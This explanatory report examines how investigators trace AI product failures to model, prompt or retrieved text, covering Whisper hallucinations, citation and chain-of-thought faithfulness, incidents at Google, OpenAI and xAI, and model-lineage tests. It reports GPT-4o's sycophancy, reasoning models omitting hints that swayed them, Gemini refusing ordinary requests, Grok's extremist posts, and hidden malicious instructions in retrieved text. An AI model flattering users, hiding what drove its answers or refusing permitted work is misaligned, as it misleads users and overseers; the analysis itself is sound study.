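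Another option is to intervene in the encoder. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to find encoder features that predict invented text. Changing ten of these features in the last layer lowered large-v3's rate of invented text on their test sounds from 86.9% to 29.0%. The word error rate on clear English speech rose only from 2.11% to 2.38%, but the character error rate on one Chinese test rose from 9.3% to 42.9%. Aparin and colleagues think this is partly because the SAE's training data contained no Chinese speech. Their rates are not directly comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because Aparin and colleagues count a clip only if it gets past Whisper's silence filter.

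These studies seem to place the fault in different parts of the network. Zolkepli adds the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, as another possible source. When the training data included the spoken phrases, adapters covering both these layers and attention reduced invented text more than attention-only adapters in all 15 comparisons. Zolkepli infers that attention-only adapters do not learn to stop, yet Wang and colleagues removed most of the invented text by retraining only attention heads. These results need not conflict, because a change at any of many points between the sound and the transcript could block the unwanted text. A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of where the fault began.

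### Whether a repair would reach existing products

If OpenAI repaired Whisper, products that use its online service could benefit immediately, as the improvement in December 2023 suggests. A company that had downloaded and fine-tuned Whisper would still have the old weights. To get the repair, it would have to redo its fine-tuning on the repaired version or copy the repair into its own model. Copying three retrained heads might work, but the company's fine-tuning may have changed how the rest of the network uses them. Some versions also differ too much in structure for copying, such as large-v3-turbo, which has only four decoder layers and therefore no layer 18 or 23 to repair.

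Smaller models that developers train on Whisper's transcripts are harder to explain. The developers usually filter out invented text first. Zolkepli argues that these models still invent text because their training data contains no examples in which the right answer is to write nothing. This is plausible, but Zolkepli did not test any of these models. Wang and colleagues mention one result that suggests otherwise. Distil-Whisper's developers found it less prone than Whisper to inventing text in long recordings.

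There is also little research on what fine-tuning changes inside a speech model. *Behind the Scenes* (2025), a study of Whisper adapted with LoRA to recognise emotions, notes that most interpretability work on speech has probed activations rather than examined how adaptation works.

### Assistants that take speech as input

Many voice assistants join an audio encoder to a text language model. The encoder turns speech into vectors, which enter the language model before the text. According to Glazer and colleagues, Qwen2-Audio combines the unchanged encoder of Whisper large-v3 with a Qwen language model, so an assistant built on it inherits from two pretrained models.

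Whisper and Qwen2-Audio share an encoder, so comparing them helps to separate its effects from those of the decoder. Glazer and colleagues gave both models 700 synthetic recordings in which an unexpected word sounds like a more likely one, such as "white lice" where "white rice" would fit. Whisper wrote the likely word in 153 cases and Qwen2-Audio in 251, a difference that must come from what follows the encoder.

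The encoder also contributes to these mistakes. Replacing the activations of an encoder component with those for white noise restored the correct word in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors and 171 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. Glazer and colleagues conclude that the encoder already favours words that fit the context. They tried every component, though, so some of these corrections may be due to chance.

They also fed each decoder the output of earlier encoder layers, which is harder to interpret. Whisper often began repeating itself. Qwen2-Audio wrote "Kids are talking by the door" at least once for 390 of 400 recordings in three languages. The sentence may come from a dataset of acted emotions. So even with the same encoder, a model's output for unclear sound depends heavily on the decoder and its training.

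### The same request as audio and as text

Suppose the furniture shop's assistant also answers the phone and gets some return deadlines wrong. The shop can give the same language model the same requests as recordings, as a speech recogniser's transcripts and as the correct text. If the model answers 80% correctly from recordings, 84% from transcripts and 90% from the correct text, transcription mistakes seem to account for 6 points of lost accuracy and working directly from sound for another 4. The model still gets 10% wrong from the correct text, and those errors have nothing to do with speech.

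*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) gives a formal version of the comparison between recording and transcript. Let A be the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct answer. For many tasks,

I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0,

which means that once the transcript is known, the audio provides almost no further information about the answer. According to the hypothesis, a speech assistant should then give the same responses, including the same wrong ones, as a recogniser followed by the same language model. This makes it important to compare individual answers. Two systems that each score 80% may fail on completely different questions.

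Measured gaps depend strongly on the task. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts both speech and text. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the model scored 7.5 points higher with a transcript than with audio, and another 5.3 points higher with the correct text. On a test of general knowledge, it scored lower with the transcript than with audio. Most of the overall gap came from one type of logic puzzle, and audio did better when the answer depended on how something sounded. According to the study, these differences do not isolate the effect of transcription errors, because replacing sound with a transcript also changes the form of the language model's input. The same limitation applies to the shop's 6 and 4 points.

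Further training can also make the comparison unfair. *Closing the Modality Reasoning Gap for Speech Large Language Models* (2026) trained Phi-4-MM, another such model, until it scored 79.8% on spoken questions. A speech recogniser followed by a Phi-4 language model scored 73.4%, and the paper suggests that working directly from sound avoids transcription errors. But the same training also raised Phi-4-MM's score on written questions from 78.4% to 83.8%, so better reasoning could account for much of its lead. A fair comparison would give the transcripts to the newly trained model.

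### Music generators

Some music generators, such as Meta's MusicGen, work much like language models, except that their tokens stand for short slices of compressed sound. Researchers can therefore train SAEs on these generators' activations, as they do with language models, and label the features by listening to excerpts instead of reading them.

*Discovering and Steering Interpretable Concepts in Large Generative Music Models* (2025) used SAEs in this way and found both familiar musical concepts and regularities that need further study. The familiar concepts are easier to check. If a feature seems to track solo piano, an investigator can test it on new recordings whose instruments are known. A pattern without an established name has no known answers to check against, and the experiments with image features showed that people's confidence that they recognise a pattern is not enough.

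To show that a piano feature also controls the music, researchers would have to steer the model with it and find that piano appears more often than when they steer in a random direction, while the tempo and other instruments stay the same.

Suppose a company adds a LoRA adapter trained on its own jingles to a music generator, and nearly every new piece features a piano. The company can vary the adapter's strength, as with the portrait app, but it should compare many pieces at each setting, because the generator chooses each token based on the earlier ones, and one different token near the start can lead to a different piece. Before using an SAE from the original generator to study the adapter's effect, the company would have to check that the SAE's features still track and control the same sounds in the adapted model.

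## Did the model, the prompt or the retrieved documents cause it?

Besides its weights, the furniture shop's assistant depends on its system prompt, the retrieved help pages and the output filter. Other products add tools, such as web search, or a memory of earlier conversations. The shop can change most parts of its assistant without training, so it can test a part's effect by changing it and running the assistant again.

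Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that the usual tests miss how an application's parts affect one another. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. A database supplies the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work, a classifier labels the situation a crisis, and a language model responds accordingly, so a moment of stress leads to a formal report. Testing the language model alone would find nothing wrong, because it responded sensibly to its input, while testing the whole chatbot would reveal the unnecessary report but not the step that led to it. The example is invented, and Neumann and Singh do not measure how common such failures are, but it makes a good case for tests that change one part of a working product and leave the rest in place.

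### Replacing one part at a time

In *component replacement*, an investigator reruns the same request with one part of the application removed or swapped. A language model's output is partly random, so the investigator runs each version many times and compares how often the behaviour appears.

Suppose the shop saves the customer's question about mattresses and the passages the search program found, then runs each version 100 times. The numbers are invented.

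| Version | Answers of "60 days" |
|---|---|
| Complete assistant | 62 |
| Current help page in place of the old one | 9 |
| One careless sentence removed from the system prompt | 58 |
| Starting model in place of the fine-tuned one | 31 |

Replacing the help page lowers the rate by 53 percentage points. To see how much of that could be chance, the shop can calculate the standard error of the difference between two rates p₁ and p₂, each from n runs:

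√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

For the help page, this is 0.056, and doubling it gives a margin of about 11 points either way, so the page clearly matters. For the system prompt, the difference is 4 points with a margin of 14, which is compatible with no effect. The shop would need about 2,350 runs of each version to have a good chance of detecting a real difference of 4 points.

Swapping the model lowers the rate by 31 points. Adding the 53 points for the help page gives 84, more than the 62 points to be explained, because the two causes interact, as they can in a crossed design. The error mostly occurs only when both causes are present.

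The shop also has to decide what to hold fixed. If it deletes the old page and runs the search again, another page will take its place. That test predicts what will happen after the deletion. To isolate the effect of the page's text, the shop can remove the page and keep the other passages fixed. To learn about returns in general, it should test many different questions, because 100 runs of one question are weak evidence about the others.

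### Finding the sentence that mattered

Retrieved passages can contain hundreds of sentences, and testing them one at a time takes at least one run for each. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, describe a cheaper method:

1. Keep the answer that the model wrote, and divide the text it was given into sentences.
2. Make a few dozen versions of that text, each with a random selection of about half the sentences.
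3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write the original answer, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)).
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from which sentences are present, with a penalty that sets most of the sentences' weights to zero.

Each sentence's weight is its score. If adding one sentence raises the probability of "60 days" from 10% to 80%, the converted value rises from −2.2 to 1.4, and the sentence should get a weight of about 3.6. The model never writes a new answer in this procedure, so there is no randomness from sampling to average out.

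Because most statements depend on only a few sentences, the penalty lets the method use fewer versions than there are sentences. In one example, an answer about the weather in Antarctica came from a text of 98 sentences. With 32 versions, the method found two sentences that were mainly responsible, and the effect of removing both was roughly the sum of the effects of removing each.

Removing random groups can also reveal causes that one-at-a-time tests miss. Suppose two old help pages both give 60 days, and either is enough to make the answer 80% probable. Removing one page changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant. But both are missing from about a quarter of the random versions, and the fit gives each a weight of about 1.8. The shop would then know to check both pages, but the equal weights don't mean that deleting one would fix half the problem.

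Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on summaries and question answering with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini. With 32 versions per answer, it matched or beat the alternatives, including removing sentences one at a time and adding up the model's attention to each sentence. Adding up attention did nearly as well on Llama but poorly on Phi. ContextCite also ranked malicious instructions hidden in the text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

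If no sentence has much effect and the answer stays probable without any retrieved text, the answer probably came from the model's weights or from a part of the input that the test did not change, such as the system prompt. The method requires the probability that the model assigns to a given answer, which some online services do not provide.

### Why a citation may not show the source

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish *corroborative* attribution, which finds text that supports a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds text that caused the model to generate it. The citations that many assistants display next to their answers are usually meant to be corroborative. The shop's assistant could have learned "60 days" from old chats and then cited a help page that happens to give the same number.

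*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as faithful only if the cited document supports the statement and also had a causal effect on it. If the document supports the statement but had no effect on it, the citation is *post-rationalized*. The paper reported that up to 57% of citations in its experiment were post-rationalized, but the experiment counted only answers that repeated words the researchers had planted.

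Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with better controls. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a question and five retrieved passages, and required one citation per sentence. They then copied four words from a sentence in its answer to the end of a passage that the sentence had not cited, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, the article was still available and the model gave the same answer, but it cited the plot summary of a Batman episode that hadn't mentioned Ledger until the researchers added the four words.

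The citation moved to the altered passage for 145 of 1,123 sentences (about one in eight) on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 25 of 864 on a fourth set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams had trained from the same model, using rewards for correct answers, did about as badly. The experiment was large enough that it would probably have detected a difference of 7 points.

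Another version of the test shows why the unaltered run matters. Khan and Bhuyan added the words to a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence. Without the added words, the model cited the passage 100% of the time, because they had chosen only passages that it cited. With the added words, it cited the passage somewhere in its new answer 79% to 90% of the time, which would look like a large effect if there were no unaltered run to compare it with.

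Khan and Bhuyan's test measures how often four copied words lead to a citation. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, but the test doesn't establish this, because the original citation may have been faithful before anyone altered the passages. The result is still a good reason not to treat a citation as evidence that the cited page caused the answer. The shop can check a particular citation by removing the cited page and seeing whether the answer changes.

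### Asking the product to explain itself

The easiest way to investigate is to ask the assistant why it said 60 days. It will nearly always give a reason, but that reason is more text from the same model and may have little to do with how the model arrived at the number.

*Reasoning models* write out a chain of thought before they answer, but it does not always mention what influenced the answer. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the model's text mentions the hint. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. Using different hints, Chen and others (2025) found rates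 of 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. Across all the models, the rate was 53.9% for hints about the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency.

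A separate keyword search found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer usually won't learn about the hint. The rates also depend on the scoring method, as three ways of classifying the same runs gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 points.

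Planted hints are unusual, but the problem also appears without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that, on ordinary test questions, models sometimes gave the same answer to two logically contradictory questions and justified it with different reasoning each time.

Reports about training are different because the cause is no longer in the text the model is reading, but there is some evidence that models can give them. According to *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), Betley and others (2025) found that models could describe habits acquired in fine-tuning, although no training example had described them. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions* also shows that a single rank-1 LoRA adapter is enough to produce this ability. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests something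 closer to self-observation by adding the direction for a concept to a model's activations and asking the model about its internal state. Models answered correctly in some circumstances.

Other results are less encouraging. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes models as unreliable at reporting their fine-tuned habits without being trained to, and instead trains them to report what they have learned. But such training can change the behaviour the model is supposed to report. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that models' descriptions of themselves are generic, and that fine-tuning models to predict their own tendency to agree improved the predictions but also shifted the tendency. Comparing the predictions with the old behaviour therefore overstates how accurately a model can describe itself.

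If the shop's assistant says it learned "60 days" from old customer chats, the shop has a reason to look at those chats. It still has to run the replacement test before acting on the explanation.

### Google's image generator, February 2024

Companies that publicly explain a failure can inspect every part of the application, but they rarely publish enough for others to check the explanation. In February 2024, Google's Gemini app produced historically inaccurate pictures of people and refused some ordinary requests. Google stopped the app from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

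Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, gave Google's explanation. Google had built the feature on an image model called Imagen 2 and "tuned" it to show a range of people, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Over time, "the model" also became more cautious than Google intended.

Neither word identifies a component. NPR (2024) took "tuning" to mean fine-tuning, which would have changed the model's weights. Raghavan's text could also describe instructions to a prompt rewriter like the one in the portrait app. The refusals could have come from the rewriter, the image model or a filter.

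Google could have told these causes apart by giving Imagen 2 the user's exact words, then the words Gemini sent it, and comparing the pictures. Raghavan reported no such test and no failure rates. While the feature was running, outsiders could collect pictures from the app, which showed that it failed but not which part was responsible. After the feature was paused, they could no longer repeat those requests.

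### OpenAI's withdrawn update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The update combined several changes, some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One added a reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes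 together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

In this account, OpenAI names a training stage and a plausible mechanism, and is unusually frank about its tests. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. However, the account contains no measurements of sycophancy and no comparison of models trained with and without each change. Restoring the old model is a replacement test of the whole update, so it cannot show whether the ratings, another change or the combination was responsible.

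Outsiders could compare answers from before and after the update, as many users in effect did, but they could not retrain the model without the new reward. The update may also have strengthened an existing tendency, since Huang and Cai found that most of the open models they studied were sycophantic before post-training.

### Grok, May and July 2025

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that a co-founder of xAI confirmed an employee had added it. The public could identify the prompt as the cause because they could read it.

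On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat published in full, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts from then on, but it did not release the changed text or say who had changed it. A new instruction would explain well why the same subject suddenly appeared in unrelated replies, but outsiders could not test it without knowing its wording. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI also did not say whether the same change caused a reply in which Grok questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust.

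A chatbot's own explanation of its behavior adds little. Grok, for example, generated a reply saying that "some rogue employee" had altered its prompts, but the reply closely matched the company's public statement, and the chatbot had no evident way of determining who had edited its prompt.

On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Outsiders first suspected a public change to its instructions. According to PolitiFact, xAI had told Grok over the preceding weekend to treat viewpoints from the media as biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the directive on the day of the posts.

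xAI later gave a different explanation. In a statement reposted on the web page *Groks instructies*, it blamed an update to code upstream of the bot, which it described as "independent of the underlying language model". xAI said that for 16 hours, old code had made Grok susceptible to the content of users' posts, including extremist ones. In a further part of the explanation, reproduced in Willison (2025), xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the instructions responsible, and it named three. One included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another was to reflect the tone of the post, and the third was to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

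The old code apparently put these instructions into the model's input, so the code and the prompt are parts of one explanation. Removing instructions and rerunning the bot is the right kind of test, and naming the lines makes this the most specific of the companies' explanations. But xAI published no counts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether deleting the three lines reduced the extremist replies from, say, 60% to none or from 3% to 2%.

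Outsiders could at least look for the lines in the prompts that xAI had been publishing since May. Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness does not appear in the history of those prompts. xAI updated the public collection by hand, and it evidently omitted some of what the bot received.

Published prompts still allowed one good outside test. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the 16 May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A business version without these instructions gave more neutral answers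 to the 41 questions.

This test is component replacement by people outside the company, and it is strong evidence that the prompts affected Grok's political answers. It also shows that the prompts had limited control over those answers. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, but about a third, mostly on social issues, had moved to the left, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). The test could not reproduce the posts of 8 July because those also depended on unpublished instructions and on the conversations Grok was replying to.

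### When a prompt triggers something already in the model

Even if xAI correctly identified the three lines, the prompt may be only part of the explanation. Telling a chatbot to match the tone of a conversation does not supply it with antisemitic remarks. Some of the wording could have come from the posts it was answering, but the model also had to be able to write that way and not refuse. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that he was not surprised by the remarks, because developers first train such models on unfiltered text from the internet. He thought the changes to the prompt encouraged the bot to reproduce toxic content.

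An investigator could test this by giving the same instructions to another model. Suppose two models each reply to 100 hostile conversations, with and without the three lines. Model A writes 1 extremist reply without them and 30 with them, while model B writes none without them and 2 with them. The lines trigger nearly all of model A's extremist replies but have little effect on model B, so the difference between the models must come from how they were trained. Even if xAI's change was "independent of the underlying language model", as the company said, it might have had a different effect on another model.

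The distinction also matters for repairs, because fixing a fault by changing the prompt does not show that the prompt caused it. OpenAI reduced its model's sycophancy by changing the system prompt, although it traced the fault to training. xAI faced a similar problem with Grok 4, which it introduced that July. The Decoder (2025) reports that the model often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, although no official instruction told it to. xAI added a note to the system prompt and said it was working on a fix to the model itself. Until that fix arrived, a company that used Grok 4 with its own prompt might still have had the problem.

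## Can outsiders learn which model a product is built on, and who must tell them?

An investigator needs to know which model a product was built on to switch off an adapter, swap in the starting model or compare token probabilities. The furniture shop knows which model it bought, but its customers usually don't, and neither do outside researchers testing its assistant. Even the shop may not know the original model if its supplier built on someone else's.

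Investigators can try to identify a model's ancestor with *lineage tests*, which measure how closely the model resembles each candidate. These tests are much more reliable when investigators have the model's weights than when they can only send it questions.

### Comparing weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examines whether two models began from separate random weights. The test relies on the hidden units, the numbers that a layer computes on the way to its output. The order of these units is arbitrary, because rearranging them together with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Unit 17 in one model therefore has no particular relation to unit 17 in a model that began from other random weights. Fine-tuning changes the units' weights but normally leaves each unit in its place.

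The test pairs each unit in the first model with a similar unit in the second, using each unit once, and checks whether the paired units appear in the same order. With five units, a fine-tuned copy might give the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, a rank correlation of 1. An unrelated model might give 4, 1, 5, 2, 3, a correlation of −0.1. Real layers have thousands of units, so a high correlation is extremely unlikely by chance. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the test can give an exact p-value (the probability that unrelated models would match at least this well).

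On 21 models with the same architecture, the test detected all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible ones. One of the models, Llemma, was made by training Llama 2 on another 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Meta's Llama 2 70B. When Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same data from different random weights, the test correctly found no relation between them.

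Someone trying to hide a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the units. A second version compares two sets of activations in each layer that would have to be shuffled the same way. It also works on models with different architectures, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B each layer of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B came from. It has no exact guarantee against false positives, but on 141 unrelated pairs its scores were distributed much like true p-values.

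A positive result shows that two models share an origin. It doesn't show which came first, or whether both descend from a third.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) presents a tool that identifies a model's likely parent. It reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that would take about 15 gigabytes to download, and compares the sample with records of 37 base models. In a test of 15 models against eight possible parents, it found all 13 true relationships and reported no false ones. The result is encouraging, but the test was small.

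The tool sometimes reports a tie, for instance when a fine-tune matches both versions 0.1 and 0.3 of Mistral 7B. Knowing the model family may be enough for a licence dispute, but an investigator measuring what fine-tuning changed needs the exact version. Otherwise, they would mistake differences between the versions for effects of the fine-tune.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

In July 2025, an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. As Bin Adil and Aamir recount, the group measured how widely the attention weights vary within each layer, which gave each model a curve from its first layer to its last. The two curves had a correlation of 0.927, while unrelated pairs typically scored between about 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied the claim. The group's analysis was later taken down, and according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no neutral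 party could rerun it.

The correlation is a good reason to investigate, but it is not proof. A curve with one value per layer leaves out almost everything about the weights, and similar designs or training methods might produce similar curves. Also, 37 base models form 666 pairs, so a coincidence that affects only one unrelated pair in 500 would probably turn up at least once. Someone who searched all the pairs and published only the most striking one could make a coincidence look like proof. A match in a unit-by-unit test would be harder to explain away than a similar curve.

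### Counting matching answers

Most commercial products don't expose their weights, so outsiders have to infer the base model from the product's answers. Foley, Rawat and colleagues made an early attempt at this in *Matching Pairs* (2023). They took ten models, each fine-tuned from a different known base, and trained a classifier to recognise each base's responses. The best version matched eight of the ten correctly. In further tests, the kind of fine-tuning data had more effect on traceability than the amount. One model became especially hard to trace after fine-tuning on Tajik, a language absent from its pretraining data.

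Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, replaced the classifier with a simple count. They sent the same short, open-ended prompts to the suspect, the possible parent and several unrelated *control* models, then counted how often the possible parent and each control gave the same next token as the suspect. They needed the controls because any two competent models will sometimes agree.

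Suppose an investigator sends 1,000 prompts to the furniture shop's assistant. A candidate parent gives the same token 430 times, and three controls do so 380, 350 and 310 times. To compare the candidate with the closest control, the investigator divides the difference between their matching rates by its standard error:

z = (0.43 − 0.38) / √(2 × 0.405 × 0.595 / 1,000) = 0.05 / 0.022 ≈ 2.3,

where 0.405 is the average of the two rates and 0.595 is the remainder. A value this high would occur by chance about 1.1% of the time. The other two controls give z values of 3.7 and 5.6. With three comparisons, the method requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/3, the next below 0.05/2 and the largest below 0.05. All three pass, so the test reports that the assistant derives from the candidate. If the closest control had matched 400 times, z would be 1.4, and the result would be inconclusive.

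Nikolić and colleagues tested this on two collections of public models. In the table, precision is the share of reported parents that were correct, and recall is the share of true relationships that the test found.

| Prompts | Precision, models with 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
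| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Testing with more prompts reveals more true relationships but also produces more false positives. With enough prompts, even a slight resemblance becomes statistically significant, and two models can resemble each other slightly because they learned from similar text. The p-value concerns only whether the candidate matches more often than the controls, not how likely it is to be the parent.

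The choice of controls therefore matters a lot. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones, which were more varied. A coding assistant compared only with general-purpose models could seem related to any other coding model.

### Distinctive mistakes

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, look for mistakes that a model makes consistently and that unrelated models rarely share. Correct answers would be much less useful, because any good model could give them. From 3,000 multiple-choice questions, they pick 40 on which the possible parent model clearly prefers the same wrong option, even when the options are reordered. They discard questions on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. The suspected derivative then answers each question with its options in four different orders, and its score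 is the share of the 160 answers that repeat the parent's mistakes.

One study tested 14 possible parent models against 56 public models, including fine-tunes, merges and compressed copies. With the threshold set so that about 1% of unrelated pairs would count as related, its method found 87.8% of the related pairs (86 of 98). The method of Nikolić and colleagues found 19.4%.

Much of that difference comes from the format of the prompts. Base models received plain text, while most of their descendants received the same questions in a chat format, which can change the next token even if the model would choose the same option. When every model received plain text, the older method ranked related pairs above unrelated ones slightly more reliably than Stemma did. At the 1% threshold, Stemma still found 89.8% of related pairs, compared with 81.6% for the best of the older methods.

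Zhang and colleagues also varied the system prompt, added retrieved text and changed the method for selecting words. Stemma found 93.5% of the related pairs. But this test used only the developers' own instruction-tuned models, so the result doesn't cover a product like the shop's assistant, which combines a company's fine-tune with its own prompt and documents. An assistant that only discusses furniture might also refuse questions about anatomy or law.

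Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, the risk of a false match grows with the number of candidates. An investigator who compares a product with 37 possible parents, none of them the real one, has about a 31% chance of at least one false match if the errors are independent. Because Stemma counts a base model and its instruction-tuned version as related, a match identifies a family but doesn't show which model in it the product was built on.

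### Using the order of the training data

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) shows that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real descendant, which is a problem for any test that relies on general resemblance. The paper's method avoids this problem by using the random order in which the developer presented the training texts, which no unrelated model could share.

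Language models remember recent training texts slightly better than earlier ones. The developer takes a sample of its training texts, asks the suspect model how probable it finds each one, and calculates

ρ = rank correlation(log p(xᵢ), tᵢ),

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the suspect gives to text xᵢ, and tᵢ is the text's position in the original training run. A descendant should tend to find the later texts more probable. An unrelated model has no reason to, even if it learned from exactly the same texts, because the developer shuffled them at random. This gives an exact p-value without any control models.

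The test covered more than 40 fine-tunes of open models with 1 billion to 12 billion weights. In all but six cases, the p-value was at most one in 100 million. The trace of the training order is weak in any single text but can be detected across many.

The method suits a developer that suspects a company of using its model without permission. A customer of the furniture shop couldn't use it unless the original developer had published the training order, as the developers of Pythia and OLMo have. The method also needs the suspect model's probabilities, or enough repeated answers to estimate them. Kuditipudi and colleagues have another version for when only some of the suspect model's text is available. The developer repeats the last part of the original training with the data in a different order, then checks which copy gives the text a higher probability. A few hundred tokens can be enough,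 but the developer has to pay for the extra training.

### Merged models and students

A merged model has several parents, and its weights can show how much each contributed. Common merging methods add the parents' weights in fixed proportions, at least approximately. Suppose two weights are (1, 1) in the base model, (1.2, 1) in fine-tune A, (1, 0.9) in fine-tune B and (1.06, 0.93) in the merged model. Subtracting the base leaves (0.2, 0) for A, (0, −0.1) for B and (0.06, −0.07) for the merged model, so the merge contains 0.06/0.2 = 30% of A and 0.07/0.1 = 70% of B.

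Bin Adil and Aamir do the same with about 500,000 sampled weights and find the mixing proportions that fit best. For one public merge with a known recipe, their estimates were within 0.011 of the published values. The method works only if the parents are among the candidates, and later training makes its results less certain. They also measure how much better a mixture fits than the best single parent, on a scale where an exact merge scores nearly 1. Merges fine-tuned afterwards score around 0.4, and fine-tunes that are not merges can reach about 0.25.

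Distillation, in which a *student* model learns from a *teacher's* answers, is harder to detect. If the student starts from its own random weights, they contain no trace of the teacher. Zhu and colleagues define such models as independent, and Bin Adil and Aamir say their tool cannot detect distillation. The Stemma test includes models labelled as distilled, but they are existing models that somebody trained further on a teacher's output. A Mistral model that learned from a DeepSeek model's reasoning, for instance, counts as a descendant of Mistral. Finding that relationship does not show whether the test could identify the teacher. A lineage test could therefore correctly report that a product shares no weights with a certain model, even though the product learned its mistakes from that model's answers.

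Developers can also plant a mark before release, such as a secret phrase that triggers a fixed reply. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning erased one earlier kind of mark and made another unreliable, and that merging quickly removed both. Its own method trains the model on a body of knowledge instead of a single reply, and the resulting marks survived the merging tests nearly intact. Planted marks help only developers who added them before release, and only people who know the mark can check for it.

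None of these methods is safe against every attempt to hide a model's origin. Zhang et al. and Nikolić et al. both assume that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade the test. A company that knew which public question set Stemma uses could train its model to answer those questions differently.

### What each party knows

If a company disclosed which model its product is built on, outsiders could skip most of the work of identifying it. But usually no single party has all the information needed to explain an answer the product gives.

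| Party | What it usually has | What it can test alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, checkpoints and training records | Effects of pretraining and post-training |
| Company that fine-tunes the model | Starting model or access to it, its own training data | Effect of its own fine-tune |
| Company that runs the product | System prompt, retrieved documents, filter settings, logs | Effects of the prompt, documents and filter |
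| User | The conversation | Whether a different question changes the answer |

The furniture shop has the information in both middle rows. In other products, these are separate companies, and each may keep its part confidential.

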